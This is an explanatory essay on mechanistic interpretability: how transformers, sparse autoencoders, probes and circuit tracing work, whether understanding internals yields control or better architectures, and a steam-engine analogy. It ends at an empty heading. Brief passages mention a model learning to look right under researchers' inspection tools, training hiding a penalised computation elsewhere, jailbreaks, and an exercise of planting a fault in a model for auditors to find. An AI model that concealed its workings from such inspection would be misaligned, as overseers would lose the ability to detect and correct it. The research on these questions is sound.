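# Whether understanding a neural network's internals can lead to intended control and better architectures

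## How a neural network works and how researchers look inside it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. Following the researcher Chris Olah, they compare this to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program without its source code. Many people in the field also want to put this understanding to use. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count knowledge as understanding only if it lets someone predict a network's behaviour or reach some other practical goal with it. The goals they name include more precise control of a network and better network design. Developers now control and design networks largely by trial and error, and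 researchers disagree about how much studying the internals can improve on that.

### From text to a prediction

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A text transformer takes in a passage and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.

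In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained several small transformers. Their 12-layer models have a vocabulary of 119,547 tokens, built from English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text. Each of these models first looks up a list of 768 numbers for each input token. These lists start the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to.

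Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For every token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. The head compares the token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the token's stream. If the input asks in French for the opposite of "petit", attention can carry information about "petit" forward to the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

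The other part is a hidden layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the token's list of 768 numbers. The layer multiplies h by the table W₁ and adds the offsets b₁ to get 3,072 numbers, and σ sets the negative ones to zero or close to it. Each of the 3,072 results is the activation of one neuron. The layer then uses W₂ and b₂ in the same way to turn the activations into 768 numbers, which it adds to the stream.

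No layer overwrites the stream. At any depth, the stream equals the token's starting list plus everything that the attention and MLP layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Because the contributions add up, it is easier to determine what one part contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into one score per vocabulary entry, and the scores into probabilities.

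A network's architecture is the fixed plan that specifies what kinds of layers it has, how large they are, and how they connect. The weights are the numbers in tables such as W₁ and W₂, which stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input.

### What developers choose and what they do not

At the start of training, the weights are random and the model's predictions are worthless. The training program runs real text through the model and computes a number called the loss, which is high when the model gave little probability to the token that came next. The program then uses calculus to find which way to change each weight slightly to lower the loss, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats the process on more text. This method is called gradient descent, and the 12-layer models of Harrasse and colleagues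 were trained with it on 3.55 billion tokens.

Developers choose the architecture, the data and the objective, but nothing in the training procedure refers to French. A model that detects the language of a passage predicts the next word better, so gradient descent tends to find weights that detect it, but no person chooses which layer or neurons do this. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares this with evolution, in which simple principles produce complex results.

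Trained networks can solve problems in odd ways. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. People would do this with simple carries, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

### Features, and why one neuron may hold several

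Several groups have looked for the property "this text is in French", so it is a good example to follow from one method to the next. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (roughly, weights) and found single neurons that are active on French tokens and inactive on nearly everything else.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition, but most treat a feature as a direction in activation space. A list of 768 activations is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and the further the point lies along the French direction, the more strongly the French feature is present. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing the feature must change behaviour related to the concept.

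In the simplest case the direction lines up with one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues think the French neuron is such a case, though they stress that this is hard to prove. The neuron also responds to French names in text that is not French, so the network's category may be closer to "associated with France" than to the category a person would have defined.

Other neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to many unrelated things. One early neuron in the 70-million-parameter model responds to "prime factors" and to a large variety of phrases that have nothing to do with it. Someone who looked only at its strongest responses would be misled, because over 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of the top 20 came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

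The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Three features can share two dimensions like this:

```
  code
      \
       \
        o---------- French
       /
      /
  law
```

Suppose the horizontal and vertical axes are two neurons, and the three arrows are each one unit long and 120 degrees apart. The horizontal neuron responds to all three features (1 for French, −½ for each of the others), so researchers can't reliably tell from its value alone which features are present. They can read a feature by projecting the point onto that feature's arrow and counting any negative result as zero.

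| Features present | Projections (French, code, law) | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and code | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is present, it is recovered perfectly. If two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and if three are present, they cancel out. Sharing therefore helps only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

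Gurnee and colleagues found what looks like this arrangement in a real model. Three neurons in one layer each respond to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. The unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations identifies "social security" almost without error. Superposition is still a hypothesis, though, and researchers dispute it because polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

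### Sparse autoencoders

If directions overlap, going through the neurons one by one will not recover them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations h of the first as a sum of a few features from a long learned list:

encoder: z = ReLU(Eh + b)

decoder: ĥ = Dz

loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The encoder computes one number for each of the m features, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Each column of D is a direction, and the decoder multiplies each column by its number in z and adds up the results. If one column is the French direction, its number in z is the strength of the French feature at that token.

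The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, which grows as the reconstructed activations ĥ get further from the real ones. The second is the sparsity penalty. Without it, the SAE could reconstruct h from thousands of features at once, and those features might not mean anything. The constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up in order to use fewer features. The SAE could reduce the penalty without using fewer features by making every entry of z tiny and every column of D correspondingly long, so designers usually fix the length of each column at one. The penalty also weakens features that are plainly present, which is harder to fix. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z.

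An SAE's reconstruction error can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. An SAE also doesn't label its features, so a person or another model has to label each one, for example as "French", by looking at the texts on which it is strong.

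### Reading with a probe

A probe goes the other way, from a known property to the activations. It is a simple classifier, in the linear case

ŷ = g(w·h + b),

where g turns the sum into a prediction and training finds the w and b that best match a set of labelled examples. To find their French neuron, Gurnee and colleagues took passages in different European languages, averaged each neuron's activation over a passage, and trained probes to name the language. They limited the probe to k neurons. With k = 1, the probe has to locate the single most telling one.

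Probes can be misleading. A neuron's average activation over a passage cannot distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns, so Gurnee and colleagues then recorded the activation on every token. A probe that is flexible enough can also learn chance patterns in its training examples. Barez and colleagues describe a standard check in which researchers shuffle the labels at random and train the same kind of probe on them. If the probe does nearly as well on the shuffled labels, its success on the real ones means little.

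Even a probe that passes such checks shows only that the property can be read from the activations, and the model may not use it. Some information in the residual stream is left over from earlier steps, and later layers may never use it. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, then test those hypotheses with other experiments.

### Testing by removal and by exchange

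To test whether a model uses one of its parts, researchers interfere with that part. They run the model normally and measure something, such as its loss on French text, then run it again with the part's activations replaced and compare the results. In ablation, the replacement is zero or the part's average value.

When Gurnee and colleagues held the French neuron at zero in the 70-million-parameter model, the loss on French passages rose by 8% on average, while the loss on other text hardly rose. This is good evidence that the model uses the neuron for French. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the same experiment raised the loss on French passages by 0.2%. The small model has about 12,000 neurons and the large one about 524,000, so the large model may detect French in many places and not need any one of them.

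The large model shows why ablation can provide evidence that a network uses a component, but not that the component is unused. Barez and colleagues point out that duplicate representations or other pathways may preserve the behaviour after an ablation. Damage also needs careful interpretation, because setting activations to unusual values can put a model in a state that never occurred in training, and part of the harm may come from that.

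In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. This avoids some of the strangeness of inserting artificial values, because the model produced the replacement values itself. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". Researchers copy one part's activations from the Italian run into the French run and check whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, that part carries information about which country the prompt names. The experiment can't detect information that the two runs share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

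Harrasse and colleagues did something similar with language. They set one language's features in the late layers to zero and added another language's features, using strengths taken from a translated prompt. The right word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking. Moving it to the top usually required changing more features or searching over strengths. Such interventions are called steering when they aim to change behaviour and not only to test an explanation.

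### Tracing a circuit

A feature that the model uses is only one step in a computation. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. The parts may be whole attention heads, features or neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses neurons, including one in a language task labeled "French connectors and conjunctions".

Lindsey and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" when asked in English, French and Chinese. They built a stand-in for the model, replacing its MLP neurons with 30 million features from a cross-layer transcoder. This relative of the SAE learns to reproduce the MLP layers' output. For each prompt, they then computed how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the answer, discarded the weak connections, and manually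 grouped features with related meanings.

In all three resulting circuits, features for "small" and "opposite" together activate the concept of "large". Most of these features are the same in all three languages, with 20 of the 27 in the shared groups active on every prompt. Separate features track the language of the text and select the word, so the French prompt ends in "grand".

These findings describe the stand-in, so the researchers tested them on the real model. When they replaced the early features that detect one language with those for another, the model gave the same answer in the new language. Replacing "opposite" with "synonym" also worked, but only at about four times the feature's normal activation or more.

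The account of the French circuit has a known gap at the step from "opposite" to "large". That step seems to depend on a change in which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the method cannot explain because it takes attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

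## The argument from understanding to control and design

Chris Olah was an early advocate of using knowledge of a network's internals to design better networks. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub), describes Olah's views when he led an interpretability team at OpenAI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with about the full range of human abilities.) Olah called the post "a pretty accurate description". He complained that machine learning researchers try many techniques on a benchmark and keep whatever raises the score. If they could see why a model works, they could improve it on purpose, which he called deliberate design. He also expected attitudes to change, as they would with bridges. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to fear in a bigger one, but once they have watched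 someone analyse a bridge's structure, they notice when nobody has done so.

Olah also thought developers could inspect a finished model and discard it if it had learned the wrong thing. They could give a model feedback during training on how it reached an answer, though he and his co-authors warned that this might teach it only to look right when examined with the researchers' tools.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a co-founder alongside Olah, made a similar case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He quotes Olah's saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He hopes for a tool like a medical scan that would find a model's faults, so that developers could fix them and scan again. Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In one trial, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using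 interpretability tools.

Much of the treatment in this analogy is ordinary training, so the scan could be useful even if nobody ever controlled a model by acting on its parts. Amodei acknowledges that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, they would still face a gap between theory and practical value. The interpretability company Goodfire goes further in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, which presents "intentional design" of a model's internal mechanisms as the aim.

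### Five premises

Broken into steps, the argument rests on these premises:

1. Networks have parts whose function people can describe correctly.
2. Acting on such a part changes behaviour as the description predicts.
3. The change has no serious side effects and holds in new situations.
4. Acting on parts works better than methods that ignore the internals, such as rewording the prompt or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data).
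5. Knowing why a mechanism works or fails shows which architecture to choose.

Premises 1 to 4 together support the claim about control, while premises 1 and 5 together support the claim about design. The claims need different premises because a designer can learn from a network without editing it, and someone can increase a feature's activation without learning what to train next.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pressed this point in the comments under Hubinger's post. He distinguished understanding the weights and activations of a particular trained model from understanding why an architecture or learning algorithm suits a task. Olah welcomed the distinction and replied that many people expect knowledge of trained models to lead to knowledge of architectures. That expectation is premise 5, which needs separate evidence.

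### Why an explanation should give any control

The philosopher James Woodward (1997) argues that understanding a thing is closely connected to being able to change it. The connection isn't obvious, since astronomers understand eclipses but can't prevent them. On Woodward's account, an explanation shows how the thing explained would have been different if its causes had been different, so an explanatory relation is one that would, in principle, support an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the broader family of theories, in which causes are "handles or devices for manipulating effects".

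The French neuron fits this account well. The claim that the small model uses this neuron for French was an explanation, a prediction of what ablating the neuron would do, and a crude instruction for changing the model.

Sharkey and colleagues include the connection to control in their definition of understanding, so the claim that understanding helps with control is nearly a truism. This leaves doubt about whether researchers have understanding in this sense or only labels that look like it.

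Woodward requires only that an intervention be possible in principle, so his account can cover eclipses even though nobody can move the Moon. This allowance matters less for neural networks, where a researcher can set any activation to any value and run the model again. Woodward's invariance condition is harder to meet, because it requires an explanatory relation to stay the same while various other things change. The relation need not survive every change, so it can be genuine even if it holds only over a narrow range.

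A later article, *Causation in biology* (Woodward, 2010), distinguishes the stability of a causal relation from its specificity. Stability is whether the relation continues to hold when background conditions change. Specificity is, roughly, how close the relation comes to one cause having one effect. A correct explanation can identify a relation that has little of either. For example, if a feature makes a model refuse dangerous requests but also makes it more formal and less willing to discuss medicine, a researcher who says that the feature causes refusals is right, but the feature is a poor means of controlling them because of its other effects. Premise 3 in effect requires stability and specificity, so it doesn't follow from the two premises before it.

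### What would count for and against each premise

A description such as "this feature stands for French" is credible if it predicts when the feature will be active on text that wasn't used to write the description. It should predict weak activations as well as strong ones, and do much better than a random label. Premise 1 would be doubtful if most parts of a network had no description that passed this test, or if the parts that passed accounted for little of what the network does. Amodei's figures illustrate the second problem. He reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Thirty million accurate labels would cover about 3 percent of a billion concepts.

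To test premise 2, a researcher writes down which behaviour should change, in which direction and roughly how much, before changing the part. The researcher should also make a change of the same size in a random direction, because if that works as well, the description of the part didn't contribute to the result. A prediction can be partly right. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped "opposite" for "synonym" inside Claude, they had to go well above normal strength, so their account of the mechanism predicted the direction of the change better than the amount needed.

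Control can also succeed without much understanding. A developer can average a model's activations over polite replies and over rude ones, subtract the rude average from the polite one, and add the difference to the model's activations as it runs. This may make its replies more polite even if the developer doesn't know what the model uses that direction for. Such a result is useful evidence that intervening on activations is a good way to control a model, but only weak evidence that understanding made the control possible.

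Anthropic's "Golden Gate Claude" shows why premise 3 has to be a separate premise. The company amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This demonstrated that the feature concerned the bridge, but it would have been a failure if the aim had been an assistant somewhat keener on bridges. Researchers could test premise 3 by measuring the model's other abilities before and after a change, and by trying inputs unlike those they used to find the change, including inputs from people who want to undo it. A noticeable drop in general ability, or a return of the old behaviour in another language or a longer conversation, would count against the premise.

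Testing premise 4 requires comparing interventions on features with other methods, such as prompting. Researchers should give each method the same examples, computing budget and effort, then compare how much unwanted change each causes for the same amount of wanted change. If a careful prompt does as well as an intervention on a feature, the premise fails for that task, however well the researchers understand the feature.

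Internal methods probably have the best prospects where outside methods have little to work with. Amodei's example is jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving answers its developers meant it to withhold. Developers now discover jailbreaks only by coming across them, and Amodei thinks that seeing a model's internals might let them block jailbreaks systematically. Wei Dai, who also commented on Hubinger's post, wrote that translating a network into readable code and then correcting it through feedback during training is "programming by nudging", which seemed to Dai a very inefficient way to program.

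In a fair test of premise 5, a researcher finds a defect in a trained network, identifies its cause, proposes a change to the architecture, and trains the old and new designs with equal compute. The premise gains support if the change reduces the defect and inspecting the new network's internals confirms that the mechanism changed as expected. It loses support if the improvement has some other cause, or if the same number of changes made without this understanding produces a better network.

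Olah estimated that an ordinary experiment gives a researcher one or two bits of information, whether the loss went up or down. Reading the resulting model could give far more. For example, in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, a cluster of neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature forms in one place, which suggests that adding neurons there could improve the network's perception of curvature. But Olah said that while his group was reaching this tentative conclusion, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other tweaks and got much better results. He saw a big gap between principled design and its competitors, which include neural architecture search, where a program tries out architectures automatically.

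Olah's best example of a success at that time was a study of the unwanted checkerboard patterns that appear in images made by neural networks because of the way one type of layer enlarges an image. He thought the study helped more with getting models to do what people intend than with improving benchmark scores.

Knowing which architecture to choose may also matter less than it seems, at least for accuracy, if many would work. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites comparisons between transformers and convolutional networks, an older design for images. The two performed about equally well once researchers matched the computing power, data and training recipe.

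### Where to act, and what a better architecture is for

People can try to control a model at three points, and each puts the strain on a different premise.

Researchers can change a running model's activations without changing its weights. This is quick and easy to reverse. The main danger is side effects, because the rest of the network learned to work with the original activations.

During training, researchers can use their knowledge of the internals to select data, or to add a term to the loss that discourages a feature. The result becomes part of the weights. But gradient descent lowers the loss by any available means. If the loss penalises a feature, training may remove the behaviour, or it may produce a network that computes the same thing in a place the researchers aren't measuring. Olah and his co-authors saw this danger in giving feedback on process.

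Control by construction means fixing the architecture before training so that a certain part has a certain job. A designer might require a medical network to pass all information through a short list of named symptoms before it gives a diagnosis. The designer then doesn't need to discover what each part is meant to do. Training may still put other information into those parts, and the restriction may make the network worse at its task.

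Interpretability can inform architecture with the aim of making a network easier for people to read, for example by having fewer features share each neuron, or of making it more capable with the same compute. These aims can conflict, since a more readable network may predict text less well and a more capable one may be harder to read, so success at one doesn't imply success at the other. Capability is in greater demand. When Olah asked machine learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, nearly all said they wanted steps they could take to improve their models. Hubinger's post describes the worry that providing such steps would speed up AI capabilities, and Olah's bet that the benefits would be larger.

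### The precedent of the steam engine

Simon and colleagues compare today's neural networks with the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics and helped prompt it. The comparison can support either side, because engineers built good engines for more than a century without thermodynamics, which later changed what they built.

Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water near Birmingham in 1712. The historian Eugene Ferguson, in *The Origins of the Steam Engine*, dates a clear understanding of its thermodynamics to around 1860. John Smeaton improved Newcomen's design without that understanding, by methodically testing its operating conditions and the proportions of its parts, much as developers now tune a network. As late as the 1820s, the French engineer Sadi Carnot wrote in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* that attempts to improve steam engines were "still directed almost by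 chance".

But Newcomen had some science to work with, even though engineers lacked a theory of heat. In his engine, cold water condensed the steam in a cylinder, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the resulting vacuum. Ferguson calls the earlier work on atmospheric pressure, by Torricelli, Pascal and others, an "indispensable prerequisite".

Steam engineers could look inside a running engine from 1796, when John Southern, who worked for James Watt's firm, fixed a pencil to a pressure gauge so that it drew the pressure in the cylinder on a sheet of paper that moved with the piston. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes how the firm used these diagrams to find out how much power a cotton mill needed. In 1834 Émile Clapeyron showed that the area inside the curve corresponds to the work the engine does, but neither he nor his fellow engineers seem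 to have seen a practical use for the theory. The first successful ship engines designed by someone who had studied thermodynamics came almost sixty years after Southern's instrument. If interpretability tools are like that instrument, their existence doesn't show that better network designs are close.

In the meantime, a wrong theory could do more harm than none. Arthur Woolf built engines in which steam expanded first in a small cylinder and then in a large one. He believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch would expand to 20 times its volume before its pressure fell to atmospheric pressure, steam at 30 pounds to 30 times, and so on. These figures were far too high, and he made the first cylinder much too small. When the engine failed, he kept the theory and looked for a nonexistent leak. He reached a working design only after years of trial and error. The word "correctly" in premise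 1 matters because a researcher with a plausible but false account of a circuit may similarly spend a long time fixing the wrong thing.

The clearest case for premise 5 is the steam jacket, a casing of hot steam around the cylinder. Watt had used one, but later engineers thought that heat was a fluid, caloric, and that steam kept all of it while expanding. They concluded that the jacket was unnecessary, and most dropped it. They knew that water collected in their cylinders, but blamed spray from the boiler. They also found by experiment that letting steam expand to more than about two and a half times its original volume brought little benefit, and this became a rule of the trade.

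Thermodynamics gave a different explanation around 1850. Steam uses up heat when it pushes a piston, so some of the steam turns to water. When the exhaust opens, the water boils off and takes heat from the metal, which the next charge of steam has to warm again. The more the steam expands, the greater the loss. The engineers' rule therefore held only for engines without jackets. Cornish mine engines had kept the jacket and ran economically, but marine engineers had no particular reason to copy them without an explanation.

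John Elder, a Glasgow engineer who knew the new theory, brought back the steam jacket in ship engines and combined it with two-stage expansion. His ship *Callao* burned 2.7 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour in 1858, when the best earlier steamers had needed about 4. These figures come from the *Memoir of John Elder*, reproduced by Electric Scotland and written by Macquorn Rankine, who helped found thermodynamics and had an interest in crediting it. The memoir puts the saving at 30 to 40 percent, while *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* gives 25 percent for another of Elder's ships. Elder changed several things at once, so neither figure measures the effect of the jacket alone. Still, the theory identified the cause of a known fault and showed which parts to combine, while practical experience had led marine engineers in the opposite direction.

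A good theory can still leave much of the engineering to be done. Rudolf Diesel worked out his engine from thermodynamics between 1890 and 1893. According to the University of Houston's *Rudolf Diesel*, which draws on the historian Lynwood Bryant, he then needed four years and much further invention to get a working engine, and another eleven years of improvement to make it ready for the market. He had hoped to attain Carnot's ideal cycle, and Scientific American's *Rudolf Diesel and his Rational Engine* notes that he failed, although his engine went on to power most heavy transport.

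A weakness of the whole comparison is that mechanistic interpretability mostly yields facts about particular trained networks, whereas Carnot's theory applied even to engines that nobody had yet built. The philosopher John Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, calls it "a very general theory of the efficiency of heat engines". Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and reserve the comparison with physics for a mathematical theory of how training proceeds.

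That theory has already changed how developers choose the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The best learning rate normally shifts as a network gets wider, so developers would have to search for it again at great expense. By analysing very wide networks mathematically, researchers found a way to scale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Developers can now find it on a small model and use it on a large one, without identifying any features in either.

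## Whether networks have parts that people can read

The claims about control and design both depend on premise 1, that networks have parts whose function people can describe correctly. Researchers have looked for such parts among the features that SAEs learn and among the network's own neurons. From 2023 most favoured features, because neurons seemed unreadable. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and in a fellowship programme at Anthropic reported that neurons are much easier to read than they had seemed.

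### The case for learned features

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) concluded that neurons, though the obvious parts to start with, are not a natural unit for human understanding, and used SAEs to extract features instead. Anthropic's summary of this work, *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components*, reports that activating a feature changes the model's behaviour in predictable ways. It also reports that different models have largely the same features, so an explanation worked out in one model might apply to others.

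SAEs also have an advantage over probes because they might find features that nobody thought to look for. A researcher who trains a probe must choose the concept, such as French, in advance. All this makes SAE features good candidates for premise 1, provided that they belong to the model and are not a by-product of how researchers trained the SAE.

### Different starts give different features

An SAE starts training from random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. If SAEs recover the features that a model uses, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and the same data, changing only the seed. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one MLP layer of the open model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds.

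The same problem appeared in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several SAE designs. SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty were more stable than those that keep only the k largest entries, even at the same level of sparsity. This is awkward because the less stable design was the more advanced one and avoids the penalty's tendency to weaken features.

Chris Potts, a Stanford researcher, explains part of the reason in *Methodological disaster zone*, his notes to a 2026 rap that makes fun of interpretability methods. Even if an SAE reconstructed the activations perfectly and used a fixed number of features, many different lists of features could do equally well. The conditions that would leave only one list are unlikely to hold in practice. Requiring fewer active features makes the features look more interpretable, but it worsens the reconstruction and leaves more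 lists to choose from.

Individual labels can still be accurate when SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. If one SAE has a feature for French legal text and another has only a general feature for French, both labels may predict activations well. But it's hard to call one SAE's features the model's own parts when most of them would have been different with another seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a practically useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. The instability matters more for someone checking that a model has *no* feature for some dangerous skill, because a feature missing from one SAE may appear in another.

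### Splitting and absorption

The researcher also chooses the length of the list, which Anthropic calls a "knob" for the resolution at which people see a model. An SAE with a short list may have one feature for French, while one with a longer list may have separate features for French recipes, French law and French dialogue, and perhaps none for French in general. Researchers call this splitting. The finer view can be accurate too, but someone who wants to act on French as a whole has to find all of those features.

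The sparsity penalty does nothing to prevent some kinds of splitting. Suppose the French direction has a strength of 1 at some token. The SAE can represent this with one entry of 1, or with two entries of ½ on two identical columns. The penalty adds up the entries, so it is 1 in both cases, as *Methodological disaster zone* points out.

Absorption is a more misleading problem, which David Chanin and colleagues studied in *A is for Absorption*. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as a direction s, and the word "short" as s plus another direction t that carries the rest of its meaning. Let s and t be perpendicular and each one unit long. Two lists of features reconstruct all the S words perfectly:

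| Columns in the list | Entries for "sun" | Entries for "short" | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and t | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| s and (s + t)/√2 | 1, 0 | 0, √2 | 1.41 |

The second list has a penalty about 29% lower on "short", so training favours it. Its first feature responds to "sun", "sand" and "seven", and a person would label it "starts with S". But it is zero on "short", because the more specific feature already represents the starting S. The label is therefore right about nearly every word it is likely to be tested on but wrong about "short", and nothing in the label explains the exception.

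More data of the same kind won't fix this, because "short" always starts with S and no example shows t without s. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that in the extreme case, where two features always occur together, no method based only on reconstructing the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The consequences would be worse for a feature labelled "request for help with a weapon", which could respond to almost every such request but stay at zero for one particular weapon that has its own feature.

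### What the features leave out

SAEs also fail to explain part of the activations, as in the GPT-4 test mentioned earlier. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that the best SAEs of the time usually did even more damage, equivalent to cutting the training compute to less than a tenth, or even a hundredth. That estimate was for an SAE at a single layer. Studying a circuit of SAE features requires SAEs at several layers at once, which may do more damage.

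Many SAE papers reported how much of the loss the SAE recovers compared with setting the layer to zero, which could make the same result look much better. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 8.0 with the layer at zero, and is 2.2 with the SAE in place. The SAE recovers 5.8 of the 6.0 points, or 97%. But setting a whole layer to zero damages the model so badly that almost any replacement looks good by comparison, and a model already at 2.0 may need a great deal of compute to improve by another 0.2. In the replies, the researcher leogao called the usual measure "really quite wonky". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wrote that researchers don't know how to evaluate an SAE's quality, though he guessed that SAEs could still be useful.

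The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reproduce is a problem for premise 1 because nobody has labels for it. If an SAE reproduces 90% of an activation, the other 10% may be noise or may contain features too rare for the SAE to have learned. Training a much larger SAE is expensive. *Methodological disaster zone* puts the training compute for GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, at over $200,000.

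### The return to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that the field was wrong to give up on neurons. He had worked on some of the early evidence against them, including a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. His essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, also describes a retrained version of the same image model, but its most relevant claim here is about language models.

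The claim is about the "poles" of neurons, a term that depends on how current models compute an activation. In the hidden layer described earlier, σ sets negative results to zero or close to it. Most current language models use a gated version, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers:

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

Here g and u are lists of weights, and the function SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The first factor acts as a gate. If g·h is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u·h is 2 and about −5.7 when u·h is −2. If g·h is −4, the gate is almost shut, so the activation stays near zero for both values of u·h.

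The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a list of numbers fixed for that neuron. A strongly negative activation adds a negative multiple of w, so it can affect the model as much as a positive one, and it may occur on completely different text. Cammarata counts the two signs, called poles, separately.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models. Earlier scores, both from 2023, were much lower. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable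 on its most generous measure.

These figures come from different models and scales, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress on one quantity. Part of the rise comes from better tools and newer models, and part from a broader definition of what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the central idea recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect new things related to what it already detects, much as a tree branch grows smaller branches. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

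A neuron that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" might seem to combine unrelated things if a researcher looked at it only after training. If superposition explains the pairing, the network grouped them because they rarely interfere with each other, and researchers would learn almost nothing from the grouping. Recursive generalization gives a historical reason for the grouping, which researchers can check by following the neuron through training. But a neuron that is easy to explain can still be hard to use for control. This one responds to both, so turning it up to get more home-repair advice might also produce more words containing "iy".

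Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what people choose to count. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting weak activations makes a neuron look broader. In small samples restricted to strong activations, Cammarata finds that about 97% of neurons do not respond to an arbitrary mixture of things. The tools also make mistakes. One reported that the *Titanic* neuron had unrelated functions because it used only the text before each token. The neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

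Counting clean poles also makes the result look somewhat better than counting neurons whose poles are both clean. If 90% of poles are clean and the clean ones are distributed at random, both poles are clean in only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9). A neuron with two clean poles can also have two unrelated functions. This may not matter to someone who only wants to read the model, since the sign of the activation shows which function is active.

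Other researchers still describe many neurons as polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) used a team of AI agents to write multi-part explanations of neurons in three open language models, and these matched the neurons' activations better than explanations written in a single pass. This doesn't flatly contradict Cammarata, because the same neuron can be described as having one function with four offshoots or as having five meanings.

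### Testing neurons by removal and by description

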